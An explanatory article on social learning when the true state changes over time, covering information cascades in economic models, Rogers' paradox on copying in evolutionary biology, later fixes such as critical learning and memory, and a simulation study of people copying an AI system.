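# Social learning when the state of the world changes over time

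## The standard model with a fixed truth, and what changes when the truth moves

Social learning means revising beliefs in light of what other people do or say, as when a diner picks the fuller of two restaurants or a farmer plants what the neighbours plant. Most theorists have assumed that the right answer stays fixed while people look for it. In a smaller literature, which runs from evolutionary biology in the late 1980s to economics and engineering today, the answer can change. Much of the economic work in this literature starts from a 1992 model in which the answer is fixed.

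Two papers introduced that model within a few months of each other. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, opens with two neighbouring restaurants, A and B, and 100 people who know neither. General reputation favours A very slightly, 51 to 49. Each person also has a private tip, and all the tips are equally reliable. Suppose 99 tips favour B, but the one person with a tip for A arrives first and goes to A. The second person, whose tip favours B, can work out that the first person's tip favoured A. The two tips cancel out, so she follows the slight edge in reputation and goes to A too. She would have gone there with either tip, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same one. All 100 end up in A, although anyone who could see all the tips would be practically certain that B is better.

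Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, set out the model that most later work on changing truths adapts. People try to match their actions to the *state*, a fact with two possible values that are equally likely at the start. Each person acts once, in a known order. Before acting, each gets a *private signal*, noisy evidence that nobody else sees. It matches the state with probability α, the *signal accuracy*, which is above one half. Each person also sees every earlier action, but not the signals behind those actions or how well they turned out, and then picks the action that is more likely to be right. Nobody gains from conforming in itself, and everybody reasons correctly.

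### Three people and a new crop

Suppose the question is whether a new crop variety is better than the old one, and a farmer's private signal is a small trial plot that gives the right verdict 80% of the time (α = 0.8). A good result is then four times as likely if the new crop is better than if it isn't (0.8 against 0.2). Under Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence, each good result multiplies the odds that the new crop is better by four, and each bad result divides them by four.

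In their survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) follow the first few people in line, named Ann, Bob, Carol and Dan. When the odds are exactly even, each goes with their own signal. Suppose Ann's plot does well and she plants.

| Who | What they see others do | Own trial | Odds that the crop is better | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | nothing | good | 4 to 1 | plants |
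| Bob | Ann planted | good | 16 to 1 | plants |
| Bob | Ann planted | bad | 1 to 1 | does not plant |
| Carol | Ann and Bob planted | good | 64 to 1 | plants |
| Carol | Ann and Bob planted | bad | 4 to 1 | plants |
| Dan | Ann, Bob and Carol planted | bad | 4 to 1 | plants |

Ann's and Bob's actions reveal their trial results, since each would have done the opposite after a bad one. The *public belief* is the probability of a state given only what everyone can observe. When Carol chooses, it is 16 to 1, or about 94%. If her own trial goes badly, her odds fall to 4 to 1, and she still plants.

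Dan knows that Carol would have planted whatever her trial showed, so her planting is equally likely whether the crop is better or worse. He should therefore multiply the odds by one, which leaves them at the same 16 to 1 that Carol faced. He ignores his own trial for the same reason she ignored hers, and the next farmer faces the same odds.

This is a *cascade*, a stretch in which people rationally act the same way regardless of their private signals. In the fixed-state model it cannot end, because every newcomer has the same public belief and a signal of the same strength, and so has the same reason to ignore that signal. Bikhchandani and colleagues concluded in 1992 that a cascade "once started will last forever, even if it is wrong."

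The cascade can be wrong. If the crop is worse, the first two trials are both wrong with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 and both right with probability 0.64. In the remaining 32% of cases they disagree, the public belief returns to even odds, and the next two farmers start over. The chance that the cascade is the wrong one is 0.04 / 0.68, or about 6%. This figure depends on what people do at even odds. In the original 1992 version they toss a coin, so Bob sometimes plants despite a bad trial, and his planting is weaker evidence. Two plantings then give odds of only 6 to 1, which still outweigh Carol's one bad trial, and the chance of a wrong cascade rises to about 14%.

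A six percent error rate is high given the information the farmers hold between them. If 25 of them pooled their trials and went with the majority, they would be wrong about once in 2,700 tries. When they decide in sequence, and follow their own signal at even odds, only about three people on average act on their own evidence before the cascade begins, and everyone else's trial goes unused. The order of arrival matters too. Two good trials followed by two bad ones lead everyone to plant, whereas the same four results in the reverse order lead everyone to refuse.

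Nobody in the story has made a mistake. Carol makes the best choice for herself, but the people behind her miss information they would have gained had she followed her own trial. Banerjee calls this the herd externality. It depends on actions being too coarse to reveal what a person knows. He contrasts his result with a case where each person announces a best numerical guess at an unknown average. Each guess then reveals the evidence behind it, so later guessers can use all of that evidence, and the guesses converge to the truth.

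### Herds, and signals without a ceiling

Writers often use "herd" and "cascade" interchangeably, but the difference matters later on. A *herd* is a run of people taking the same action, whether or not they ignore their private signals. Ann and Bob formed a herd when they both planted, even though each was acting on a trial. In a *cascade*, a person's private signal could not have changed their action.

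Whether a cascade can start depends on how strong a single signal can get. In the farming example, no trial shifts the odds by more than a factor of four, so no single trial can overturn a public belief of 16 to 1. Signals with such a limit are called *bounded*. *Unbounded* signals have no limit, so a strong enough one can overturn any public belief. In one example from the 2021 survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues, the signal is a number between 0 and 1, with higher numbers likelier in one state and lower numbers likelier in the other. A draw of 0.99 carries odds of 99 to 1, and a draw of 0.999 carries odds of 999 to 1. Such draws are rare, but one of them can reverse a long herd. According to the survey, Smith and Sørensen showed in 2000 that, in this two-state setting, people are sure to reach the truth eventually if and only if signals are unbounded.

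With bounded signals, a cascade never ends on its own, but it is easily broken because it rests on the evidence of about two people, however many have joined since. In the example, publishing one more bad trial lowers the public odds from 16:1 to 4:1. The next farmer with a bad result of her own is then at even odds, and she follows her own plot again. Suspicion that conditions have changed can have the same effect as news, as the 1992 paper already notes.

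### Two ways for the truth to move

In the simplest model of a changing truth, the state still has two possible values but can switch between them. *Social learning in a changing world* (Moscarini, Ottaviani and Smith, 1998) adds one parameter to the 1992 model, the *switching probability* ε, which is the probability that the state changes to its other value after each person's decision. People know the state can change but don't observe when it does. Setting ε = 0 gives the fixed-state model. At ε = 0.01, which Huang (2022) pairs with α = 0.8 in *Action Volatility in a Changing World*, the state changes once every 100 periods on average.

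Huang also gives an equivalent description that shows how evidence ages. In each period, with probability 2ε, an unseen toss of a fair coin redraws the state. Half of the redraws leave the state unchanged, so it changes with probability ε. A past signal keeps its full accuracy if no redraw has happened since, and has no value as evidence about the current state if one has. With ε = 0.01, the chance that there has been no redraw shrinks by 2% each period and falls to one half after about 34 periods. A trial that was 80% accurate when it took place is therefore only about 65% accurate about the state 34 periods later, and 54% accurate after 100.

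The public belief fades in the same way. Write q for the probability that the crop is the better one. If a period passes without anyone learning anything, the next person's starting point is

q′ = (1 − ε)q + ε(1 − q),

which is always closer to one half than q was. During a cascade nobody does learn anything from the latest action, so this fading is all that happens to the public belief. With ε = 0 it would stay frozen; with ε above zero it slides back towards the range where a private signal counts, and this is why cascades on a switching state come to an end.

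The other kind of moving truth is a number that drifts, such as the level of demand for a product, which goes up or down by a random step each period. In these models, people typically estimate the number instead of choosing between two actions. Suppose the steps have a typical size (standard deviation) of 1, and each private reading of the current level has a typical error of 2. A reading that is 12 periods old combines its original error with 12 steps of drift, so its typical error as an estimate of today's level is 4.

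If the number were fixed, it would make sense to average all the readings, and 100 of them would reduce the typical error to 0.2. When the number drifts, a plain average of the last 100 readings is off by about 5.7, much worse than the latest reading alone. The best plain average uses the last four readings and is off by about 1.4. More refined methods keep all the readings but gradually reduce the weight of older ones. The main choice is then the *gain*, the weight an estimate gives to new evidence relative to the previous estimate.

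Drift also shows that wasting information and failing to settle on the truth are separate problems, though the cascade story combines them. People who announce numerical estimates can reveal everything they know, as in Banerjee's guessing example, so there need be no cascade and no wasted signal. They still never settle on the truth, because it keeps moving. Even someone who knew yesterday's level exactly would be off by a typical step today. Similarly, with a two-valued state and ε = 0.01, someone who was certain of yesterday's state could be at most 99% sure of today's before seeing new evidence.

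### From learning to tracking

When the state is fixed, the natural test of a group is whether it eventually learns the truth. Economists call this *asymptotic learning*, which means that the public belief comes arbitrarily close to certainty about the true state. When the state keeps moving, every group fails this test, even one that shares all its evidence and reasons perfectly, so the test is no use for comparing groups. A group can still *track* the state, which means keeping its estimates close to the state as it moves. Sensible measures of tracking are the long-run share of correct actions (or, for a drifting number, the average size of the error) and the *reaction lag*, the time between a change in the state and the group's move to the newly correct action.

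A crowd that settles permanently on one action does better than farmers who ignore one another when the state is fixed, but worse when it switches. In the fixed farming example, such a crowd would be right 94% of the time. With a switching state, it would be right half the time in the long run, because the state spends half its time at each value. Farmers who never looked at one another would be right 80% of the time in either case.

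There is also a tradeoff between accuracy and speed. Suppose that everyone can see past signals, and that each person goes with the majority of the most recent 25, including their own. They are almost never wrong if the state has not changed lately. With a memory of only five signals, they are wrong about 6% of the time. The longer memory would therefore be better if the state were fixed. But suppose the state changes once every 100 periods. After each change, outdated signals outnumber new ones for a while, and this lasts longer with the long memory. Over the 100 periods, the long memory leads to about 12 wrong actions, nearly all of them just after the change. The short memory leads to between seven and eight, with about two just after the change and the rest spread over the remaining periods.

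Theorists therefore look for a *steady state*, in which behaviour follows the same statistical pattern in every period although the state itself keeps changing. Lévy, Pęski and Vieille (2022), in *Stationary social learning in a changing environment*, study such equilibria when people can either pay for private information or rely on others. They find that even a tiny chance of change greatly affects how much people can learn from one another. A society stays responsive only if some members regularly act on fresh evidence, which limits how much anyone can gain by watching others.

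## Evolutionary models of copying in a changing environment, from 1988

The anthropologist Alan Rogers studied the value of copying in a changing world ten years before economists added a changing state to the cascade model. In *Does biology constrain culture* (1988), he imagined the snerdwump, a species with a rudimentary form of culture. Some snerdwumps find out for themselves how best to behave, which takes effort, and others avoid that effort by copying. Rogers showed that copying would spread among snerdwumps, but that once it had spread they would be no better off on average than if none of them had ever copied.

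Biologists call this result Rogers' paradox. It is hard to reconcile with the common belief that humans owe their success as a species to learning from one another, though it is not self-contradictory. Economists later derived a similar result for people who choose whether to pay for information.

### Rogers' model, step by step

In every generation one behaviour is best, such as eating one kind of mushroom and not another. Learners investigate for themselves, which lowers their fitness. Copiers avoid this loss by imitating a randomly chosen member of the previous generation. Individuals with higher fitness leave more offspring, who inherit their parent's way of learning. The environment changes between generations with probability ε. In the version that most later work uses, a change always brings conditions that have never occurred before, so every old behaviour becomes wrong and stays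 wrong. The simplest version also assumes that learners always find the best behaviour.

Suppose a share s of the population copies. Write Q for the chance that a copier is right and A for the share of the whole population that is right, both averaged over many generations. Learners are always right, so A = (1 − s) + sQ. A copier is right if the animal it copied was right and the environment hasn't changed since, so Q = (1 − ε)A. Substituting the first equation into the second and solving for Q gives

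Q = (1 − ε)(1 − s) / (1 − (1 − ε)s).

Suppose the right behaviour is worth 1, learning reduces the payoff by 0.2, and ε is 0.05, which means one change every 20 generations on average. A learner always gets 0.8. A copier gets 1 when right and 0 when wrong, so its average payoff is Q.

| Share copying | Copier's payoff (Q) | Learner's payoff | Average payoff | Share of population that is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
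| almost none | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 95% |
| 79% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 84% |
| 90% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.67 | 69% |

The first copier has only learners to imitate, so it goes wrong only when the environment has just changed. It does better than the learners, and copying spreads. Copiers then increasingly imitate other copiers, whose behaviour may go back many generations, and Q falls. It reaches 0.8 when about 79% of the population copies. If copying spread further, learners would do better than copiers and the learners' share would grow again. The population therefore settles at this level, where everyone gets 0.8, the same as before copying appeared.

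The population has also become worse at tracking the environment. All of its members used to be right, but now only 84% are on average. The benefit of less individual learning exactly offsets the harm from the extra mistakes. These mistakes come in bursts after the environment changes. In the generation after a change, all the copiers are wrong. Two generations later, about half the population is still wrong, and ten generations later, about 7% is.

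The table also shows that some copying would be good for everyone. The average payoff peaks at about 0.85, when roughly half the population copies. The population can't stay at that mix, because each learner could raise its payoff from 0.80 to 0.90 by copying instead. This is close to Banerjee's herd externality, in that a learner's fresh information helps whoever copies it later, but the learner gets nothing in return. Ecologists see the same pattern in flocks where some birds find food and others follow them to it.

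The result depends little on the exact formula for Q. The argument requires that a learner's payoff not depend on how many others copy, and that a copier's payoff fall below the learner's when nearly everyone copies. The two payoffs must then meet at the learner's level. Mesoudi's online tutorial *Model 18* works through a case in which individual learning succeeds half the time and ε is 0.1. The population settles at 83% copiers, and the average payoff is 0.3 with or without them. If the environment never changes, copiers take over completely and the average payoff rises, because a correct discovery then stays correct.

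### Copying first and checking afterwards

In Rogers' model, each animal either always copies or never does, whereas real animals can do both. The best-known reply to Rogers, *Critical social learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007), analysed the *critical social learner*, which copies first and investigates alone if the copied behaviour proves unsatisfactory.

With the numbers above, everyone in a population of critical learners ends up with the correct behaviour. Copying works 95% of the time, so a critical learner has to investigate in only one generation out of 20. Investigating lowers the payoff by 0.2, so the average payoff is 1 − 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.99. The gain is larger when individual learning often fails. In the tutorial's example, where it fails half the time, a population of critical learners averages about 0.87, compared with 0.3 for individual learners or for Rogers' mixture.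 Those who copied the correct behaviour keep it and half of the rest discover it themselves, so it becomes more common until the next change.

Enquist and colleagues found that critical learning always beats pure copying and usually beats learning alone. A population of critical learners can resist invasion by other strategies, unless copying is very inaccurate, the environment is highly variable, or copying reduces fitness much more than learning alone does. How often learning alone succeeds makes little difference to this.

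Critical learners do less well when checking reduces their fitness. Franz and Nunn (2009), in *Rapid evolution of social learning*, simulated this and found that critical learners became common only when the environment changed at a moderate rate and learning alone reduced fitness moderately. The numbers used above show why. If checking reduces fitness by 0.1, a population of critical learners averages 0.89. A plain copier living among them neither checks nor learns alone, so it gets 0.95. Plain copiers therefore spread until they make up about 63% of the population and everybody gets about 0.875, which is less than 0.89 but still better than 0.8. If checking reduces fitness by less than 0.04, plain copiers can't spread. If it reduces fitness by more than 0.16, critical learners can't spread, and the population returns to Rogers' mixture.

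For critical learning to solve the paradox, individuals must also be able to discover that they copied a bad choice in time to do something about it. An animal that copies a diet can often tell fairly soon whether the food agrees with it. But the farmers in the 1992 cascade model never see how well anybody's choice turned out, and people who adopt a common opinion about a distant future event may wait years to find out whether it was right.

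"Unsatisfactory" is also harder to define when a behaviour can be better or worse instead of right or wrong. In *Adaptive strategies for cumulative cultural learning*, Ehn and Laland (2012) modelled solutions that people can refine step by step, such as an axe made by sharpening a rock, drilling a hole in it and adding a handle. Each refinement makes the whole harder to copy. Pure copying again brought no lasting gain. Critical learners did better than individuals who learned only on their own, but only if they set a high enough standard for what counted as good enough. If they accepted anything that worked at all, they stopped improving it, and their average fitness fell as they took over the population.

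In one of Ehn and Laland's examples, the environment changes in 1% of generations and each further refinement brings a smaller benefit. The best standard is three refinements for an individual but six for the group. An individual who goes beyond three does the extra work, but much of the benefit goes to later copiers, so the externality returns even among critical learners. The most productive strategy in the model is that of "individual refiners", who use no standard and always try to improve on what they have copied.

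### When neighbours copy neighbours

In Rogers' model anyone can copy anyone. In *Rogers' Paradox Recast and Resolved*, Rendell, Fogarty and Laland (2009) put 6,400 simulated animals on a grid, each with eight neighbours. The environment changed with probability 0.1 in each round. When the animals could copy anyone and their offspring could settle anywhere, the outcome was close to Rogers'. When they could copy only neighbours and their offspring could settle only nearby, the outcome was often worse. When learning reduced fitness more, copiers took over almost the whole grid and average fitness fell below that of a population made up only of learners.

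This happens because copiers at the borders between groups get fresh information from neighbouring learners without doing the learning themselves. They do better than the learners, so the copiers' territory expands. Copiers further inside it can imitate only one another's outdated behaviour and do badly, but no learner lives close enough to replace them. Occasionally a mutation produces a learner in the interior, but its neighbours immediately copy it, do better than it does, and replace it. In a variant where survival depended on fitness, copying could spread until the whole population died out.

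Rendell and colleagues compare the interior of such a territory to an information cascade. The comparison is partly apt, because in both cases people or animals copy behaviour that reflects almost no recent evidence. But the farmers in a cascade each make the best choice they can, while a copier in the interior would often do better to investigate. Copying survives there because offspring settle near their parents. When offspring could settle anywhere, restricting copying to neighbours made no difference to the results.

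Rendell and colleagues also used the grid to compare critical learners with *conditional social learners*, who investigate alone first and copy only if that fails. In a uniform environment, critical learners did better over most of the range tested. When the best behaviour also differed from place to place, a neighbour's behaviour was more often wrong for the copier's location, so critical learners often lost fitness through both copying and learning alone. Conditional learners then did better over a much wider range than before. Critical learners typically did better again once learning alone reduced fitness about ten times as much as copying.

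### How quickly the mix of strategies can shift

Rogers assumed that genes change much more slowly than behaviour. In the worked example, the share of copiers therefore stays near 79% both just after a change, when copying is useless, and in long stable periods, when hardly anyone needs to investigate. Franz and Nunn let this share respond in every generation. They simulated 200,000 generations for each of many combinations of learning cost, rate of change and value of the right behaviour.

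After a change, copiers did badly and learners multiplied. Once the right behaviour was common again, copiers multiplied. Most learning, which carried a payoff penalty, therefore took place when it was needed, and most copying took place when the right behaviour was common. The average payoff rose above that of a population made up only of learners, even though no individual behaved in a more sophisticated way than in Rogers' model.

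The size of the increase depended mostly on the stakes. The largest increases were about 0.3% where the right behaviour added a tenth to an animal's basic fitness, about 15% where it doubled basic fitness, and about 120% where it multiplied basic fitness by 11. The last case is extreme, so the 120% figure is a poor guide to ordinary foraging or toolmaking. Rogers' result remained a good approximation when the environment changed often, when the stakes were low, or when learning reduced fitness either very little or very much. Franz and Nunn think that early humans faced slower change and higher stakes than that, but they concede that the right values are hard to determine.

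So the objection shows that Rogers' result is not a general law, and it is probably stronger for people than for animals with fixed habits. People needn't wait for selection to change the mixture, because they can start investigating when they suspect conditions have changed. Experiments have tested whether they do so at the right times.

### What kind of change, and what people remember

In the model so far, a behavior that is wrong now never becomes right later. If the environment instead switches back and forth between two conditions, as the state does in most of the economic models, everyone who was wrong becomes right again when it changes. With a learning cost of 0.2 and ε at 0.05, this makes little difference: the share of copiers rises from 79% to 83%, and the average payoff is still 0.8. The effect is much larger with a learning cost of 0.6. Learners then get 0.4, while copiers are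 right at least half the time, however many there are. Copying takes over completely, so nobody bears the learning cost, and the average payoff rises from 0.4 to 0.5 even though the population no longer responds to the environment.

Rendell and colleagues also found that pure copying could raise average fitness when there were few possible conditions and learning greatly reduced fitness, but the mechanism was different. Their environment had ten possible conditions, nearly right behaviour earned part of the benefit, and learning reduced fitness by at least half of what the right behaviour added. The effect appeared only when animals copied and reproduced locally, because the offspring of successful parents started life with their parents' behaviour and gave neighbours good examples to copy. It vanished when offspring started with a random behaviour instead.

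In Rogers' model, faster change means less copying. At a learning cost of 0.2, the share of copiers is 96% when the rate of change, ε, is 0.01, 56% when it is 0.1, and zero when it reaches 0.2. That copying declines as change speeds up is one of the most consistent findings in the field. But nearly all the models behind it allow each individual to know only one behaviour at a time, so learning a new one means forgetting the old, even though remembering it is worthwhile when conditions recur.

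In *Social learning and memory*, Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler (2023) gave simulated individuals a memory for many behaviours. The environment switched between two conditions, such as wet and dry, and the 200 individuals could tell which one they were in. Each individual picked a behaviour from memory and, if it seemed poor, either copied someone or invented a new one. Copiers favoured behaviours that had recently worked well. The tendencies to copy and to forget were inherited and could evolve.

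When individuals could hold only one behaviour, copying followed the usual pattern and became less common as the environment became less stable. When they could remember and forget behaviours, it became more common instead. With a change every 20 steps, or about ten in a lifetime, individuals knew some 60 behaviours on average. Just before a typical change, about 128 of the 200 individuals already knew a behaviour suited to the condition about to return, so they could use it at once and others could copy them. With a change every 1,000 steps, usually nobody already knew a suitable behaviour.

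Forgetting also helped individuals do better on average. Those who remembered everything, up to a limit of 500 behaviours, coped with the changes but often picked a mediocre behaviour from the many they knew. This advantage of forgetting depends on the assumption that people choose imperfectly among the behaviours they know.

The result holds only where old conditions return. Ammar and colleagues' model changes the account of when copying should spread, but they don't compare their populations with ones that never copy, so they don't answer Rogers' question of whether copying leaves a population better off.

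The results of a computer tournament, published in 2010, had already suggested that memory was important. Entrants in the Social Learning Strategies Tournament submitted strategies for simulated agents, which could collect and update information about many behaviours and decide when to use it. According to Ammar and colleagues' summary, the more successful strategies relied more on recent information than on old. It was also crucial to use past experience to judge how the environment had been changing and to predict how it would change next. A strategy that does this adjusts its gain to the speed of change, as a good estimator of a drifting number does.

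*Memory, innovation and vertical learning* (Ammar, Fogarty and Kandler, 2025), a later paper by the same team, examines where remembered behaviours come from. In its model, children either inherit everything their parent knows or start with nothing. When the environment changed more often than about twice in a lifetime, inheritance was a disadvantage because it filled children's memories with poor behaviours as well as good ones. When change was slower, inheritance helped because it preserved knowledge of a condition that nobody alive had experienced. The benefit was small if people could easily invent something good, but much larger if 95% of inventions were nearly worthless, because lost knowledge then took a long time to replace.

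### Adding an AI system that learns from everyone

Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky (2025), in *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction*, added an AI system that people could copy and that itself learned by copying people. They simulated 1,000 people in an environment that changed with probability 0.01 at each step. People with the right behaviour survived to the next step with probability 0.93, and the others with probability 0.85. Learning on one's own succeeded with probability 0.66, or about 0.63 after a 5% penalty. Copying another person or the AI system carried no penalty. After each step, the AI system updated to match the population.

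Each simulation ran for 200,000 steps. Collective world understanding, the paper's measure of success, was about 0.58 both when people could only learn alone and when they could also use the AI system. Making the AI system cheaper or more reliable relative to human teachers didn't change it.

This result is less surprising given that the "AI system" is a single number, the share of people who were right at the end of the previous step. Anyone who consults it is right with that probability, and copying a random person gives almost the same odds. Consulting the AI system in this baseline is therefore a second way of doing what Rogers' copiers already did, and the argument about equal payoffs applies to it unchanged. The system cannot compare many people's answers and pick out the best one, and it has no information that people lack. The model also has only one right behaviour, the same for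 everyone. Collins and colleagues call it highly simplistic and offer it as an aid to intuition.

The more useful part of the paper examines what would raise the average. Making the AI system unavailable whenever people could expect to do better by learning alone greatly reduced reliance on it but did not change the average. Critical learning, in which people saw the AI system's answer and investigated for themselves if it was wrong, raised the average. It helped whether the environment changed with probability 0.01, 0.1 or 0.5 per step, but it helped less when change was very fast.

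The two policies differ in when people make the judgement. The first relies on how good the AI system is in general, and the second on whether a particular answer has worked. The second is more powerful because the simulated people can always tell whether an answer has worked, which is the same generous assumption that Enquist and colleagues made. General judgements may still help if they are good enough. In *When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?*, Bhatt, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) report resolving a variant of the paradox with a method that helps agents narrow down which ways of learning to prioritise.

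How often the AI system updated also mattered among critical learners. Beyond a certain frequency, updating more often added little. Updating too rarely lowered the average, and lowered it more when the environment changed faster.

Collins and colleagues then let the AI system investigate the world for itself, as a system does when it runs code to see whether it works. Unlike in Rogers' set-up, the source that everyone copies now brings in fresh information. When the AI system learned accurately and with little effort, the average rose substantially, even if people accepted its answers uncritically. If it learned with little effort but was often wrong, it spread its errors and the average fell, unless people checked its answers. This case is more relevant to present-day AI agents, which search and experiment on a large scale. The outcome depends on how accurate they are and how well people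 can check them.

The last set of simulations dropped the assumption that copying leaves a person's own abilities intact. Each time people learned from the AI system, their chance of succeeding alone fell by a tenth, so seven uses more than halved it. When the AI system was the only source to copy, even critical learners had a lower average than they did without this loss of skill. When they could also copy other people, with a larger penalty but no loss of skill, the population gradually moved away from the AI system and the average stayed high.

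## Why cascades end when the state can switch, 1992 to 2002

In the fixed-state model, a cascade lasts forever unless news arrives from outside. The 1992 paper by Bikhchandani and colleagues contains an example in which a cascade ends without any news, because people know that the state may have changed. The first 100 people face a fixed state, and each has a signal that is 90% accurate. Just before the 101st person decides, there is a 10% chance that a fair coin toss redraws the state, so the state changes with probability 5%. It stays fixed from then on. Everyone knows these odds, but nobody sees whether a redraw has happened.

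If people could see the state itself, their common behaviour would shift with probability 0.05. The probability would be almost the same if they could see all earlier signals, because about ten new signals would be enough to identify the state again. When they see only earlier actions, the probability of a shift is at least 0.0935, over 87% higher than if they could see the state.

### How a possible change breaks a cascade

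In this version of the farmer example, trials are 90% accurate and the first 100 farmers have ended up in a cascade of planting the new crop. A farmer who thinks the odds are even tosses a coin, as in the original 1992 model. The table shows what the 101st farmer should think.

| | No change possible | 10% chance of a redraw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that planting is right, before her own trial | 94.0% | 89.6% |
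| Chance that planting is right, after a bad trial | 63.3% | 48.8% |
| What she does after a bad trial | plants | does not plant |

The possible redraw lowers the public belief by less than five percentage points. That is enough to make it slightly weaker than a single trial, because it was only slightly stronger before. The farmer therefore goes back to using her own trial, whether or not the state has changed.

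Her choice also informs others again. If she refuses to plant, the 102nd farmer can tell that her trial was bad. If his own trial is bad too, he also refuses, and the 103rd farmer then refuses even after a good trial, because it cancels only one of the two bad ones. Two bad trials in a row are enough to replace a cascade of planting with a cascade of refusing, and the probability of this is 0.0935.

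That figure is a minimum. If the 101st farmer's trial is bad and the 102nd's is good, the two cancel out and the 103rd farmer is in the same position as the 101st was, so a reversal can still start with him. Including these slower routes raises the probability of a reversal to about 0.103.

Bikhchandani and colleagues call such reversals *fads*, meaning drastic swings in behaviour with no obvious outside cause. The state has not changed in about 59% of the two-step reversals, but most of those swings are improvements. The 9.35% consists of about 4.7% in which the farmers drop a crop that was wrong all along, 3.8% in which they respond to a real change, and only 0.9% in which they abandon a crop that was right and still is. The farmers seem fickle mainly because their earlier agreement rested on so little information.

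Behaviour in the example can shift only if the chance of a redraw is above about 9%. If it were 8% instead of 10%, the 101st farmer would still plant after a bad trial, and so would everyone after her, even though the state would change 4% of the time. A cascade can therefore survive a single small risk of change, which leaves open what happens when the risk recurs.

### A chance of change after every decision

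In 1998, Moscarini and colleagues modeled a state that can switch after every decision. In their model, people who are indifferent follow their own signals.

A farmer's own trial can change her decision only if q, the public belief that the new crop is the better one, lies between 1 − α and α. If q is above α, she plants the new crop regardless of her trial, and if q is below 1 − α, she refuses it regardless. With trials that are 80% accurate (α = 0.8), the cascade regions are the beliefs above 0.8 and below 0.2. The switching probability does not affect these boundaries, because the state can switch only after she has decided.

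Outside a cascade, the public belief changes in two steps. Each farmer's action reveals her trial, so everyone first updates on it by Bayes' rule. If she plants, the belief about the state she faced becomes

r = αq / (αq + (1 − α)(1 − q)),

and if she refuses it becomes

r = (1 − α)q / ((1 − α)q + α(1 − q)).

Everyone then allows for a possible switch before the next farmer decides, which gives

q′ = (1 − ε)r + ε(1 − r).

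Inside a cascade only this second step takes place, with q in place of r, and one can write it as

q′ − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(q − ½).

This line implies that every cascade ends. In each period of a cascade, the distance between the public belief and one half shrinks by the same proportion, 2% if ε is 0.01. A private trial can affect a farmer's choice when the public belief is between 1 − α and α. This interval surrounds one half, so the public belief must enter it after a finite number of periods. The next farmer then uses her own trial, even if the state has not changed and no announcement or better-informed newcomer has arrived.

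The constant pull towards one half also means that the public belief is no longer a *martingale*, a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. With a fixed state it is a martingale, and theorists use this to prove that beliefs settle down. With ε = 0.01 and a public belief of 0.7, the expected belief in the next period is 0.696. Moscarini and Ottaviani (1995), in *Economic Models of Social Learning*, point out that the martingale property returns if one treats the whole sequence of past and future states as the unknown. Beliefs about which crop was better on a particular date are not expected to rise or fall, but each new farmer needs to know about a later date than the previous farmer did.

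### Twenty-one farmers

Suppose that α is 0.8, ε is 0.01, the two states start out equally likely, and the first two farmers both have good trials.

| Farmer | Public belief before deciding | What decides the action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | own trial (good, so she plants) |
| 2 | 0.794 | own trial (good, so he plants) |
| 3 | 0.930 | the public belief |
| 10 | 0.874 | the public belief |
| 20 | 0.805 | the public belief |
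| 21 | 0.799 | own trial |

Two matching actions raise the public belief to about 0.93, and the next 18 farmers copy them regardless of their own trials. The next trial that matters is the 21st farmer's.

The 18 copiers gain from copying. Their chance of being right starts at 93% and falls towards 80%, averaging about 86%, whereas their own trials would have been right 80% of the time. In this model, watching others makes people more accurate only during cascades, because outside a cascade everybody follows their own signal, as they would if they had seen nobody. Copying harms those who come later, as in the fixed-state model.

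Someone who has seen only the actions would give the 21st farmer's trial a 68% chance of being good. If it is good, she plants, the public belief jumps back to 0.93, and another 19 farmers copy her. A long spell of uniform behaviour can therefore consist of several cascades in a row, with about one person in 20 checking the evidence. If the 21st farmer's trial is bad, she refuses, and the public belief drops to 0.499, so a single refusal removes nearly all the confidence that had built up.

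By the same arithmetic, such a crowd can be slow to react to a change. Suppose the new crop becomes the worse one just after the second farmer plants it, and stays worse. Farmers 3 to 20 still plant it. The 21st has an 80% chance of a bad trial, which would end the cascade, but if her trial is good, she and the next 19 farmers plant the worse crop. Even after a farmer refuses, refusing becomes the new cascade only after two more bad trials in a row.

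Moscarini and colleagues similarly conclude that a custom can outlast its usefulness even when many people privately hold evidence against it. None of them can tell how many others hold such evidence. Moscarini and colleagues suggest consumer purchases as an application, where firms improve their products in ways that buyers cannot directly see.

### The longest possible cascade

A cascade lasts longest if it starts from the strongest possible public belief. Since people stop revealing their signals once the belief passes α, the best case is a belief of exactly α followed by one more supporting action. Before any fading, the belief is then

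α² / (α² + (1 − α)²),

which is the belief that two matching signals would give with a fixed state. For α = 0.8 it is 0.941. Its distance from one half is (α − ½) / (1 − 2α(1 − α)). The cascade ends once fading has brought that distance down to α − ½, so the greatest length K satisfies

(1 − 2ε)^K = 1 − 2α(1 − α),

or

K = log(1 − 2α(1 − α)) / log(1 − 2ε).

With α = 0.8 and ε = 0.01, K is about 19.1, so at most 19 people in a row can copy. In the worked example only 18 did, because the evidence from the first farmer had already faded slightly when the second one acted.

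The right-hand side of the equation for K is the probability that two independent signals about the same state agree, which is 68% here. The left-hand side is the probability that K periods pass without a redraw of the state, when the chance of a redraw is 2ε in each period. The longest cascade therefore lasts until the probability that the state has not been redrawn falls to the probability that two signals agree.

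The next table gives the largest number of people who can copy in one cascade, for different signals and speeds of change.

| Signal accuracy (α) | ε = 0.001 | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 326 | 32 | 6 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 272 | 26 | 5 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 192 | 19 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 9 | 1 | none |

Slower change lengthens cascades because old evidence stays useful for longer. Weaker signals lengthen them because a newcomer with a poor signal has less reason to trust it over a weakening public belief. This second effect is unfortunate because the people who know least, and would gain most from pooling what they know, go longest without adding to public information.

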